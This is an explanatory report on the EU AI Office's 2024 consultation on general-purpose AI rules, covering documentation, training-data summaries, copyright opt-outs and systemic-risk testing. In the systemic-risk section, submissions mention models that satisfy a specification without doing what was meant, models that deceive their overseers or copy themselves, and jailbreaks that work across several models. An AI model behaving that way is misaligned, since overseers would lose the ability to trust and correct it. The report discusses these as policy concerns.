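# Providers and civil society in the EU's 2024 consultation on general-purpose AI rules

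## What the AI Office asked in summer 2024, and who answered

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which companies can build into many systems. The duties in that chapter fall on providers, the companies and other bodies that develop such models and place them on the EU market. The Act states these duties briefly and leaves the detail to later documents.

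In summer 2024 the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the rules on general-purpose models, asked companies, campaign groups, academics and copyright owners what the details of those rules should be. It received 427 submissions, which informed a voluntary Code of Practice for providers and a compulsory template for describing training data.

### The duties and the Code

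Article 53 of the Act gives providers four duties, which the European AI Office summarised in the consultation's background paper, *Multi-stakeholder Consultation FUTURE-PROOF AI ACT*. Providers must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. They must give information to downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on top of their models. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters are exempt from the first two duties unless the model presents a systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary.

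In the Act, "systemic risk" means a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at scale. Under Article 55, providers of these models must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and mitigate the systemic risks, protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and track and report serious incidents.

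Article 56 provides for the Code of Practice, which spells out how a provider can meet these duties. Codes of practice were a late addition to the Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained almost nothing on generative AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the member states' governments and the European Parliament each drafted rules for general-purpose models, but neither included codes of practice. Then, in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper opposing "un-tested norms" for such models and proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Article 56 probably grew out of that paper, though outsiders cannot trace exactly how, because the institutions held their final negotiations in private.

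A provider that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, but does not gain the legal presumption of compliance that comes from following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the Commission has requested and published. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the independent experts Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025), acknowledges that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The main benefit of signing is an easier relationship with the regulator. The Commission has announced that it will concentrate on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it can take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. A provider that doesn't sign has to show some other adequate means of compliance and can expect more requests for information. Even a provider that disliked the idea of a Code had a reason to take part, because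 the Commission could write common rules itself if the Code failed or proved inadequate.

Every provider is legally required to fill in the training-data template, whether or not it signs the Code, which is voluntary. The AI Office used one questionnaire to inform both documents.

### Seven weeks in summer

The European Commission opened the consultation on 30 July 2024 with a press release, *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024), two days before the Act entered into force. It moved quickly because the Act's rules for general-purpose models would apply from August 2025 and the Code had to be ready by 2 May 2025. The AI Office first gave respondents six weeks, until 10 September, then extended the deadline to 18 September. The consultation period included all of August, and the form was available only in English.

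On the same day, the AI Office issued a separate call for people who wanted to help draw up the Code. That call closed on 25 August, more than three weeks before the consultation did. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals applied (European Commission, *AI Office received strong interest for participation*, 2024). To be eligible, companies needed existing or planned operations in the EU, civil society organisations needed a presence there, and academics needed relevant expertise. Eligible applicants could join online working groups and comment on each draft. Providers, as the main addressees of the Code, were also invited to dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the groups.

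The consultation had no entry requirement comparable to the one for the drafting, and all respondents received the same questions. Organisations could take part in either or both, so the roughly 1,000 applicants to the drafting and the 427 consultation submissions are separate counts of overlapping groups.

### How the questionnaire worked

COMMUNIA, a Brussels-based association that campaigns for the public domain, published its completed form under the consultation's title, *Multi-stakeholder Consultation FUTURE-PROOF AI ACT* (2024). The form contains all 28 questions, which the AI Office grouped in three parts. The Office invited respondents to answer as many as they liked.

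| Part | Subjects | Questions | Main ways of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | 1–9 | Lists to tick, short comments |
| 2 | Systemic risk: types, assessment, technical mitigation, internal governance | 10–25 | Lists to tick, four grids of measures to rate, short comments |
| 3 | Review and monitoring of the Code | 26–28 | Short comments, one ranking |

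Before reaching the questions, respondents filled in a page about themselves and chose one of eight categories: provider of a general-purpose AI model, downstream provider, other industry organisation, academia, civil society organisation, rightsholder (including the bodies that collect royalties), public authority, or "others". The three business categories each included anyone "acting on behalf of" such companies. A trade association with model developers among its members could reasonably have ticked either "provider" or "other industry organisation", and the form had no rule for choosing between them.

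More than half the questions concerned systemic risk, although Article 55 applies to far fewer companies than Article 53. The four grids in that part listed 51 measures in total. Respondents marked how far they agreed that providers should take each measure, choosing from two levels of agreement ("strongly agree" and "somewhat agree"), one of disagreement ("disagree"), "neither agree nor disagree" and "I don't know".

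The wording matters more than the lopsided scale. The AI Office asked what providers "should" do in the current state of the art. A company that already tested its models in a certain way could strongly agree that providers should do so, and still object to a Code that obliged them to. A campaign group that wanted a binding rule would give the same answer. Respondents could also approve all 51 measures without saying which ones were worth the money or which should come first. High approval is therefore weak evidence that companies and their critics wanted the same Code.

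Several other questions made it easier to ask for additions than for cuts. Respondents could call the AI Office's list of systemic risks comprehensive or say that it needed further or more specific risks, but the form had no box for those who found the list too long. On documentation, the AI Office asked which items already had good practices, and then whether the Act's minimum list needed additions. The first documentation question was about existing industry practice, but the answers are easily misread as votes on what providers ought to disclose.

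This design made sense because the Act had already fixed the duties, so asking whether providers should document their models at all would have been pointless. The experts also had to publish a first draft by mid-November, and tick-box answers are quick to count. The AI Office still left room for objections. It asked three times about the greatest challenges a provider could face, four times how the rules could make allowances for small companies, and once what information providers should be able to withhold about their training data.

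Most comment boxes held only 700 characters, roughly a hundred words. COMMUNIA used one to explain what a copyright policy has to consider, when an opt-out from training should take effect, and why models already trained should stay as they are. Anyone with a longer argument could upload a single Word document, for which the AI Office supplied a template organised by the subjects of the four drafting groups. The Actuarial Association of Europe, in *AI Office Consultation on Trustworthy general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2024), warned its readers that a summary could hardly capture answers given by tick-box and ranking. Many respondents gave their reasoning in the upload, so the uploads became important when outsiders tried to obtain the submissions.

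### The respondents

The figure of 427 comes from Oliver and colleagues' third draft. The Commission rounded it to "almost 430" in *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024) and to "more than 430" on a later web page, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In the announcement of September 2024, it named the kinds of respondent but did not say how many of each had responded.

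The AI Office showed a breakdown of respondents at the online meeting that opened the drafting, on 30 September 2024. CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies, took part and reported the figures in *CEPIC contributes to EU consultation on Code of Practice for AI models* (2024). According to CEPIC, 32% of respondents came from industry, 25% were rightsholders, 16% came from civil society and 13% from academia. About 250 were organisations based in the EU, and at least half of all respondents represented start-ups or other small organisations. These second-hand figures need some care, because the same article also mentions "over 1,000 written submissions". CEPIC seems to have confused submissions with applications to join the drafting.

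CEPIC's percentages, applied to 427 submissions, give about 137 from industry, 107 from rightsholders, 68 from civil society and 56 from academia, leaving some 60 for public authorities and everyone else. "Industry" here seems to combine the form's three business categories, and providers, the companies the rules bind, were a small part of it. According to correspondence from early 2025 about access to the submissions, 22 came from providers, or about one in twenty. Rightsholders outnumbered them almost five to one. A percentage of "all respondents" therefore mostly reflects the answers of respondents who would never have to carry out the measure in question. The Actuarial Association of Europe, for example, neither provides nor deploys AI systems, and answered because its members increasingly work with them.

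### What the public can read

The AI Office told respondents that it might publish all contributions and asked them to leave out anything confidential. Organisations could keep the name of the person who filled in the form private, and individuals could ask for full anonymity. The AI Office promised only a summary based on aggregated data, without direct quotations.

In January 2025 two academics requested the submissions under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents. Both used AsktheEU, a website that publishes such requests and the replies. Gorwa, a researcher at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, asked for all the submissions on 8 January, under the title *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*. The Commission extended its deadline from 29 January to 19 February, then missed the new deadline. After it sent a message about the request, Gorwa offered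 to accept only the 22 submissions from providers. Gorwa argued that releasing these would take little work because the Commission had already identified them and would not need to consult the companies again, since everyone who used the form had accepted that their contribution might become public.

After two reminders, the Commission sent a reply with five attachments and then another with fourteen. Its covering emails don't describe the files, and Gorwa has not recorded on the site whether they satisfied the request. Nineteen files are too few for 22 submissions at one per file, and at least one file in each batch was probably the Commission's letter. The Commission may have combined several submissions in one file or withheld some, so the providers' answers may not all be public.

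A parallel request shows that released submissions can be incomplete. Veale, writing from an address in London, had asked for *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI* a day before Gorwa. The Commission first replied that it no longer accepted requests from non-EU citizens living outside the Union, but then handled the case. Veale narrowed the request to 15 documents: eleven submissions from public authorities, one further document from a provider, and the papers of three named organisations. The Commission sent 16 attachments. According to Veale, eight of the documents lacked the Word files that respondents had uploaded with their forms, and in many cases these files were "the entire substance of the response". Veale lodged a formal appeal in September 2025.

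Many respondents published their responses themselves without waiting for the Commission to do so. Like COMMUNIA, the Greek digital-rights group Homo Digitalis (2024) and the audiovisual authors' body SAA (2024) put their completed forms online. Others published standalone papers, including the software trade association SIIA (2024), the data-policy think tank CIPL (2024) and the Center for Data Innovation (2024), whose submission is ten pages long.

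These documents are good evidence of what particular organisations wanted and why, and the longer papers contain arguments that would not fit in 700 characters. But they are not a representative sample of the 427, so if nine in ten published papers opposed a measure, we could infer very little about the share of respondents who opposed it. Advocacy groups and trade associations publish such papers because their job is to persuade officials and their members like to see them doing it, while a company that builds models has less to gain from publishing its negotiating position. A trade association's paper is an imperfect substitute for the missing company submissions because it has to suit a wide membership. SIIA's nearly 400 members include academic publishers and financial-information firms as well as AI developers.

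## The September 2024 submissions on documentation, training data and copyright

Some published submissions skip some or all of the first nine questions, which cover documentation, training data and copyright. CIPL's paper begins at question 10, SIIA declined to discuss copyright, and SAA, which represents screenwriters and directors, commented only from question 5 onwards. The best public evidence of what providers themselves wanted is the European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (2025), a set of slides that officials showed in January 2025. It covers only the training-data questions.

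### What to tell customers and regulators

The AI Act contains two minimum lists of what a provider must document, and the AI Office reproduced both in the form. The list for downstream providers (Annex XII) includes the model's intended tasks, licence, size, architecture and accepted formats, and the type and origin of its training data. The list for the AI Office and national authorities (Annex XI) adds the main design choices and the reasons for them, how the provider obtained and filtered its data, the computing power used for training, and the model's energy consumption.

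SIIA's *Multi-stakeholder Consultation on Trustworthy General Purpose AI* (2024) recommended model cards as the "bedrock" of transparency. A model card is a short document in which developers describe how they trained a model, how it performed in tests and what its limits are. The association urged caution about any requirement beyond current practice, because disclosure can expose trade secrets and make models easier to attack. It added that providers cannot foresee everything their customers will do with a model and should have to document only what they can reasonably know. It said later versions of the Code could require more if experience with the first version showed a need.

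SIIA acknowledged that practices differ between companies, so a Code based on the best practices would still force some companies to improve. But the leading companies would in effect decide what counts as adequate, and a useful practice that none of them had adopted would have little chance of entering the first Code.

In its *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation ‘Future-Proof AI Act’*, the Center for Data Innovation, part of a technology-policy think tank, also argued for restraint, but on the grounds that each audience needs a different level of disclosure. A company that builds a product on someone else's model needs to understand how the developers trained and tested it, and a model card can help. Most people could do little with the same detail, in the Center's view, and compulsory publication would raise concerns about trade secrets, competition and misuse, especially if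 it included the training data. The Center wanted the AI Office to ask civil society and others what they need to know, and then require only the minimum that would meet those needs.

Few respondents would have disputed the principle, since the Act already has separate provisions for customers, authorities and the public. The main disagreement was over how much information the public should get. The Center's position on this was stricter than the practice of some companies. OpenAI, for example, had published the system card for its GPT-4o model on its website. CIPL recommended that card as an example of good evaluation practice, and also listed the protection of proprietary information among providers' challenges.

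In *Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), Liberties, a European network of civil liberties groups, argued that exceptions to transparency should be minimal and proportionate, with authorities overseeing them and courts able to review them. It accepted that providers could summarise some datasets or remove some information to protect other interests. Its most ambitious request was that general-purpose systems above a certain size or level of use should meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Liberties reasoned that people often don't know about bias in an opaque system, and so cannot hold anyone to account for it.

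The Code could hardly have added such duties to the Act. A practical objection also follows from SIIA's point about unforeseeable uses. The high-risk rules depend on what a system is for, and the developer of a general-purpose model may never learn that a customer has turned it into a recruitment tool. But the company that builds the tool is still responsible for it, and may be unable to meet that responsibility if the model's developer has told it too little. The AI Office recognised this in the form, explaining that downstream providers need documentation partly to meet their own legal obligations.

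Homo Digitalis made a narrower request that would have been easier to fit into the existing lists. It wanted providers to tell authorities whether they had used personal data for training, testing or validation and, if so, to demonstrate compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It also wanted downstream providers to receive evidence of compliance. The Center had warned the AI Office against duplicating existing law, and data protection authorities can already demand such evidence. The proposal would probably have helped small companies that buy access to a model the most, because they cannot demand this evidence themselves.

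### The training-data summary

The Act requires the public summary of training content to be "sufficiently detailed". Each side could find support in recital 107, which explains this duty. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* reproduces the recital. Under the recital, the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, for example by listing the main data collections. But it should be comprehensive in scope instead of technically detailed, and it has to take account of trade secrets.

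In June 2024, before the consultation opened, Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) published a policy brief with a draft template for summarising training data. They wrote it on behalf of two non-profit organisations, the European think tank Open Future and Mozilla. They first set out which rights and interests entitle people to information about training data, then designed the template to serve those interests while protecting trade secrets and the privacy of people who appear in the data. COMMUNIA and Liberties cited the brief in their submissions. Open Future and Mozilla revised the template after a workshop with experts from industry, academia and civil society. The second version, Open Future's *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (2024), begins with the total size of the training data. Open Future announced it in *Sufficiently detailed summary* (2024) on 19 September,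 one day after the consultation closed, so respondents had worked from the first version.

The blueprint also had a supporter at Hugging Face, an AI company that responded to the consultation. In the company's post *EU Training Data Transparency*, someone who had advised on the template called it among the most comprehensive proposals so far and praised how it handled the necessary trade-offs. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers openly share models and datasets, so it has less to lose from disclosure than a company that keeps its data secret. The post is therefore weak evidence of what other providers would have accepted.

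The requests for detail differed mainly in how far they went below the level of the dataset:

| | Scraped websites | Licensed content | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMMUNIA | Crawling method and a weighted list of the top domains | The licensor, and whether the licence is exclusive | No ground for withholding this basic information |
| SAA | The actual websites | The rightsholders who granted licences | Further detail could stay confidential between negotiating parties |
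| Industry and providers, as summarised by the AI Office | No individual works or web addresses | No specific objection listed | A broad interpretation, covering exact proportions and data treatment |

COMMUNIA (2024) described its approach as proportionate and practical. For every stage of training, providers would list their primary datasets, describe all other sources and give the dates when they collected the data. A weighted list of domains would show which websites contributed most to the scraped material and how much came from each. The list would probably include a national newspaper but almost certainly not a novelist's small personal website.

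SAA wanted the names of the websites, licensors and other suppliers, not only the largest, because authors and their representatives need to work out which models are relevant to their repertoire. CEPIC, the picture agencies' association, also called for transparency about input data. SAA's members are collective management organisations, which license works and collect royalties on behalf of many authors, and they need information about individual works to pay the right people. SAA proposed that providers share this information in confidence during licensing negotiations rather than publish it. This is much the same principle that the Center for Data Innovation adopted, that different audiences should receive different levels of detail.

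According to the European AI Office, industry and providers opposed disclosing individual works or web addresses, the precise composition of the data, specific methods of processing it, model architecture, and legal advice. They argued that too much detail could create security vulnerabilities or damage their competitive position. Both concerns are plausible. Someone who knew which obscure websites a company regularly scraped could plant misleading material there to try to influence its next model. A rival that knew the exact mixture of sources could copy choices that a developer had reached through many expensive experiments.

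These arguments are much weaker against a list of large, well-known domains, because an attacker can already guess that developers scrape popular websites. The weights in COMMUNIA's list are more sensitive because they reveal something about the data mixture, though a provider could rank the domains without giving percentages. The template the Commission adopted in 2025 requires a list of the websites that supplied the most data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported.

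In the same slides, the AI Office grouped rightsholders with NGOs and summarised their main demand as "work-by-work disclosure" of all sources. Some respondents must have asked for this, but it poorly describes what COMMUNIA and SAA wanted the public to see. A complete list of works would also be hard to compile. COMMUNIA pointed out that no public repository records which works are in the public domain or openly licensed, so a provider often cannot tell the legal status of a scraped page.

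Liberties considered even a full list of websites only a first layer of disclosure. It wanted people to be able to learn whether providers had used their personal data, which they cannot infer from a site's name. Homo Digitalis was more concerned that people be able to understand the summary, and suggested that providers test it on users before publication.

### Opt-outs and licences

Developers copy works when they collect training data, and copying normally requires the rightsholder's permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns and other information. Anyone may copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose unless the rightsholder has "opted out" by expressly reserving the right, for example in machine-readable form for works online. A separate exception in Article 3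 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out of it.

Liberties accepted the text and data mining exceptions as the legal basis for training on copyrighted works. It thought the opt-out gave everyone certainty and let rightsholders withhold their works and negotiate a licence. SAA disputed this legal basis. Drawing on a study by Dornis and Stober, it argued that text and data mining extracts only semantic information, roughly what a work means, whereas a generative model also learns from the work's syntax, or how the author put it together. This matters because copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas. SAA concluded that the exception cannot justify every use of works in generative training, and that providers therefore need licences.

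The AI Act gives some support to the view that the mining exception applies to AI training. It requires providers to identify and respect reservations under Article 4(3), which would be odd if the exception never applied. But SAA claimed that the exception doesn't cover all of the copying involved, and the requirement doesn't resolve whether it does.

SAA wanted collective licences, under which one agreement covers a large repertoire and authors are paid whatever their individual contracts with producers say. It also wanted providers to be liable if they turned down a licence available on fair terms. Several SAA members had publicly reserved their authors' rights, and some had written to AI companies, but SAA said the companies seemed uninterested in negotiating. The Center for Data Innovation asked the AI Office to make clear that the Code would add no copyright burdens and would only help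 providers comply with existing law.

SIIA gave no reason for leaving copyright out of its paper. Its members include academic publishers, which own large catalogues of protected works, and AI developers, which might want to use those works. SIIA may have omitted the subject because these members would have struggled to agree on licensing.

### A photographer's picture on someone else's website

Suppose a photographer sells a picture to a magazine, and a blogger copies it from the magazine's website. The photographer doesn't want AI companies to train on the picture, so they add an instruction to the robots.txt file on their own website. Domain owners use this file to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which parts of a site to avoid. An AI company's crawler follows the photographer's instruction, but then downloads the same picture from the blog, where the robots.txt file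 contains no restriction. The picture ends up in the training data even though the crawler followed every instruction it encountered.

The photographer could not have prevented this with robots.txt, because only the blogger controls the blog's file. COMMUNIA's answer to question 6 said more generally that whoever controls a domain sets the signal, and that may not be the rightsholder. It wanted providers to recognise identifiers attached to individual works as well. One example is the C2PA standard, which lets a creator attach information about a picture to the file. If the photographer had recorded an opt-out this way and the blogger had copied the file intact, the company's software could have found the opt-out after the download and discarded the picture.

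This method can also fail, because websites often strip attached information when they resize an image, and a screenshot never contains it. Homo Digitalis listed two techniques that can cope better with copying. A digital watermark is embedded in the picture itself. Fingerprinting software calculates a code from the picture's visible features and looks for a match in a database, as YouTube does to find protected videos. If that database were a public registry of opt-outs, the photographer could register the picture once, even after it had begun to circulate, and the company could find the reservation wherever it had downloaded the copy.

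COMMUNIA and Homo Digitalis both supported public registries and a small number of standard identifiers. Most of their written answers to this question are identical, so they are better evidence of coordination than of independent agreement. COMMUNIA also wanted a vocabulary that would let rightsholders refuse generative AI training while permitting other kinds of mining. It argued that the current variety of signals raises costs and creates legal uncertainty.

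The Center agreed that providers needed clarity, but it opposed mandatory technologies because best practice and copyright policy might both change. The concern is reasonable because no work-level method has clearly become the standard. Registries and fingerprints would also require companies to check enormous numbers of files, and some matches would be false. But waiting hurts people like the photographer. If robots.txt is the prevailing practice, a Code based on current practice gives them no effective way to opt out copies of their work on other people's sites.

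SAA doubted that any technical tool would suit individual authors. Most have licensed their works to several companies, which distribute them on many platforms. SAA also asked whether opt-outs mean that authors must take formal steps to enjoy copyright, an objection that applies to COMMUNIA's registry as much as to robots.txt. Under its preferred system, providers would take licences from collective management organisations, which would then deal with any authors who wanted to keep their works out.

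Marks and registries are useful only if providers check them. Homo Digitalis therefore proposed regular public reports on the requests providers received from rightsholders, how they handled those requests and how many rightsholders they contacted for permission. It also proposed that independent auditors periodically check whether the safeguards worked.

### Models already trained

Under COMMUNIA's proposal, an opt-out would also come too late to affect a model whose training had already begun. If a company started training a model in March and the photographer registered an opt-out in June, the company would have to remove the picture from its datasets and keep it out of any new model, but it could continue to offer the March model. Each provider would record the date training began and, when it released the model, publish that date as the cut-off for opt-outs.

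On this question, the civil society group COMMUNIA took a position that suited providers well, since they might otherwise have to retrain their models at great expense. In the form, it wrote that removing works from a trained model was not technically possible at the time. On its website, it added the legal argument that the copying that copyright law regulates has already taken place by the time training ends, assuming that the model stores no copies of the works.

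The technical reason would no longer hold if developers found a reliable way to erase the influence of a single work. The legal reason depends on an assumption that SAA rejected, arguing that copies also arise inside the model. Some models can reproduce parts of their training material almost word for word, most readily when a text appeared in the data many times. COMMUNIA's argument is therefore stronger for an obscure picture that appeared only once in the training data than for the lyrics of a famous song.

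The cut-off also limits what rightsholders can do with the training-data summary. Liberties expected disclosure to help rightsholders decide whether to opt out. But if they learn only from the summary that a company has scraped a particular site, training is already over, and under COMMUNIA's rule they can protect their works only from later models. SAA's licensing system would at least pay them for the earlier use.

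COMMUNIA also disagreed with many rightsholders about models' outputs. One option in question 5 was for providers to prevent their models from generating infringing content. COMMUNIA warned that automatic filters can detect protected material but cannot assess its context, and so block lawful quotations and parodies. It had seen this problem in the debate over Article 17 of the Copyright Directive, which makes large content-sharing platforms responsible for what their users upload. Where a provider also runs the AI system that people use, COMMUNIA wanted any such filter to come with safeguards for users before and after it blocks content.

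## The September 2024 submissions on systemic risk

Questions 10 to 25 of the form concerned only the most capable models. The AI Office began with a draft list of systemic risks that providers of these models should look for, based on a recital of the AI Act and on international approaches. Homo Digitalis published the list with its own answers.

| Group | Risks on the list |
|---|---|
| Malfunctions | Bias and discrimination; misinformation and harm to privacy; major accidents, such as the disruption of a critical sector; loss of control |
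| Malicious use | Disinformation; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking |
| Other | Negative effects on public health, safety, democratic processes, public and economic security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |

"Loss of control" covered failures to keep a model in line with human intentions, including a model's capacity to copy itself, train other models or control physical systems.

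### Which risks to count

The first two groups describe ways a model could do damage, while the last only names what could be harmed. CIPL warned that categories such as "safety" and "society as a whole" were too broad. It asked the AI Office to name actual harms, such as harassment or extremism, and to say which risks mattered most at each stage of a model's life. Homo Digitalis objected to the same group because bias and harm to privacy are themselves violations of fundamental rights, so the list described two rights in some detail and covered the rest in a single phrase near the end. It wanted the AI Office to give fundamental rights more prominence and spell out their full range. Both organisations wanted more detail, but CIPL's changes would have narrowed what providers had to look for, while Homo Digitalis's would have widened it.

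Homo Digitalis also wanted the Code to refer to the risk of infringing rights instead of the risk of harm. It cited the EU's Court of Justice, whose case law doesn't require people to prove harm to show that someone violated their rights. For example, if a chatbot revealed a patient's diagnosis to a stranger who did nothing with it, the disclosure would still infringe the patient's privacy. Homo Digitalis feared that under a harm test, providers could deny that their design caused the damage, and that the people affected would lack the documents and expertise to prove otherwise.

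The Act's definition of systemic risk is hard to apply to discrimination, because it covers only risks specific to the most capable models, and much discrimination involves ordinary software. The same definition required the AI Office to include fundamental rights, but a Code that covered every possible infringement would no longer have focused on what distinguishes these models from others.

Liberties was more concerned that the few firms developing almost all high-impact models could concentrate economic power, and could gain ideological power through the values they build into their models. It also worried that AI would spread faster than society could adapt, straining the labour market, education and public debate. It thought the AI Office should treat a model's impact as significant if the model had a large effect on even one national market, such as Estonia's.

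Concern about concentration extended beyond digital-rights groups. The Actuarial Association of Europe warned that most firms in a market could come to rely on a single model, which could destabilise the market and worsen problems such as discrimination. It wanted the AI Office to work with the European Central Bank and the EU's financial supervisors on systemic risk in the older, financial sense, as in the 2008 crisis. ALLAI's *Trustworthiness of GPAI* (2024), a submission from a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, made the same comparison and predicted that providers would become "too big to fail". It also pointed out that large models often share components, and that studies had found that the same jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, can work on several of them.

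ALLAI wanted to add job losses, declining skills, environmental damage and unfair competition to the list of systemic risks. It suggested that providers manage the pace of their releases and make sure that no model became overly dominant. A company is unlikely to hold back a product because it is too popular, and competition authorities and governments are better placed to deal with most of these problems.

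ALLAI also wrote at some length about loss of control. It considered the AI Office's category too narrow, because developers struggle to specify precisely what they want, and a model may learn to satisfy the specification, and so appear to work correctly, without doing what they meant. ALLAI also listed models that deceive the people overseeing them, and sudden jumps in capability when developers use AI to improve AI. Its paper covered both present injustices and future catastrophes, although people often divide civil society into groups that care about one or the other. Submissions from organisations that specialise in loss of control, such as the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, are hard to find in public.

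Industry groups wanted a narrower, or at least clearer, list. In *The AIA Code of Practice* (2024), Padova and Thess, lawyers at the firm Wilson Sonsini, asked for a clear list of risk domains. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade association, published their paper in August while the consultation was open. SIIA and the Center for Data Innovation both recommended using the risk domains that international bodies already agreed on. SIIA pointed to the G7's code of conduct, the voluntary commitments that leading developers had made to the White House, and the work of the American standards institute NIST and the new government AI safety institutes. A company that already follows these would have less extra work in Europe. The Center added that the AI Office would struggle to recruit top researchers and could benefit from others' work.

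The Center also wanted the Code to separate "actual" from "speculative" risks and to base providers' obligations mainly on those already observed. This request fits poorly with its first one. In September 2024 there was ample evidence of biased outputs and AI-generated disinformation, but no known case of anyone building a biological weapon with a model's help. Ranking risks by what had already been observed would have put many of the rights groups' concerns first, while the safety institutes were devoting much of their testing to weapons and hacking.

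Concentrating on known problems keeps companies from spending their safety budgets on scenarios that may never occur, but it works badly for rare and irreversible harms, because the first observation could be the catastrophe. The Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects, so the Code could not have been limited to damage that had already happened. The Center's distinction would be easier to defend if test results counted as observations. When a model helps testers plan an attack, they learn something about the risk even if no one has carried one out.

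SIIA proposed narrowing the task differently, by considering only "marginal risk". A provider would compare the danger from its model with the danger from the next best alternative. A chatbot that gives instructions anyone could find in a library adds little danger. In the form, the AI Office had already mentioned "uplift studies", which similarly compare what people can do with and without a model. The comparison is useful, but the result depends heavily on the alternative chosen. If each company compares its new model with a competitor's equally dangerous one, every model will seem to add almost no danger, even as the overall danger grows.

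### Thresholds, forecasts and safety cases

Questions 13 and 15 listed 20 measures for assessing risks, several of which a company could use together. It would first set a risk threshold, the level of danger or capability at which it would stop or add safeguards. It might decide not to release a model that enabled an untrained person to make a nerve agent, for example. Before and during training, it would forecast the model's capabilities to give itself time to prepare. It would then test the model at several points in development, including before its own staff started using it, and again when the risks changed, such as after giving the model access to a web browser. To justify the release, it would write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model stayed below the threshold. After release, it would monitor user reports and incident databases for new risks.

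The value of a safety case depends on its threshold, and there was no agreement on where thresholds should be. The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* was still open when the AI Office's consultation closed. Homo Digitalis wanted the Code to define unacceptable risk clearly and specify who decides what is unacceptable, with help from independent assessors. ALLAI wanted thresholds to stay flexible because new capabilities and better tests could make fixed ones obsolete.

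Flexible thresholds are risky because a company whose model is about to cross one has a strong reason to find it outdated. As a partial safeguard, ALLAI proposed requiring providers to notify the authorities when new evidence affected a threshold or showed that it had become inadequate. ALLAI did not say that the authorities should have to approve the new threshold.

The Actuarial Association was sceptical about how much any of these methods could achieve, because providers can assess the risks they think of but not the "unknown unknowns". A company may never think to test for discrimination against autistic people or members of minority religions, for example. The association also warned that providers would be overconfident in their safeguards and underestimate the severity of the risks. It recommended regular checks and stress tests under realistic assumptions that others could challenge.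 Insurers use similar methods, but they can usually estimate losses from long records of past claims, which developers of new AI models do not have.

ALLAI wanted providers to assess a model's potential for new abilities as well as those it had already shown, because testing can miss some abilities. Researchers often test for an ability by setting a task that seems to require it, so they can miss anything they didn't think to test. A model may also do things after release that it never did in testing, because users prompt it differently or developers improve it further. One method ALLAI recommended was Skill-Mix, which tests whether a model can combine skills it has learned in tasks it has not seen before. Skill-Mix can show how readily a model generalises, but developers cannot use it to predict which dangerous ability will appear next.

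The same concern led ALLAI to criticise how the Act identifies the most capable models. It expected the AI Office to rely mostly on the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. But a better training method can make a model more capable without more computation. ALLAI wanted officials to also consider a model's generality, meaning how well it performs across varied and unfamiliar tasks. The Code's drafters could do little about this, because the Act sets the threshold and leaves changes to the Commission.

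ALLAI also asked providers to forecast effects over many years, including gradual changes in employment, education and democracy, and to consider how small harms might add up. This is much harder than testing for a particular skill, such as writing working malware, which a company can do in a few weeks. A company has no experiment to show how its model will affect schools in ten years, so its forecast would probably be guesswork.

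CIPL's main concern was that providers have limited knowledge of how others use their models after release. It wanted flexible assessment methods suited to each model. It left all the rating grids blank because it did not know how the AI Office would interpret an answer such as "somewhat agree", and thought a single choice could not account for different models and uses. The AI Office therefore could not include CIPL's views on many of these questions in a count of who agreed.

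### Who should test the models

The Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing, but lets them use internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". The AI Office therefore asked whether providers should involve independent evaluators and give them suitable access to the model and related information.

The case for external evaluation is that providers should not be the only judges of their own models. A company that has spent heavily on training a model wants to release it, and its employees know this when they decide which tests to run and how to interpret a worrying result. The Actuarial Association warned that business goals can influence whether companies identify and resolve ethical problems. Homo Digitalis feared that internal assessments could become a "performative check box exercise". Outsiders may also think of risks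 that the company's staff have missed, which would help with the unknown unknowns that the actuaries raised.

CIPL wanted third-party risk assessment to be voluntary, and said the decision to use or require outside checks should depend on the context and how dangerous the model could be. None of the industry papers rejected such checks outright. SIIA's recommendation gave them some support, because the developers who signed the White House commitments had promised testing before release, partly by independent experts.

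There are practical reasons not to make external evaluation routine. Thorough testing can require deep access to a model, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak or theft. Evaluation is also expensive, and the cost would burden small providers most. CIPL listed the shortage of AI experts among providers' general difficulties, and a requirement to hire independent experts would increase demand for them. SIIA observed that the science of measuring advanced models was still at an early stage, so an outside evaluation might be expensive and reveal little.

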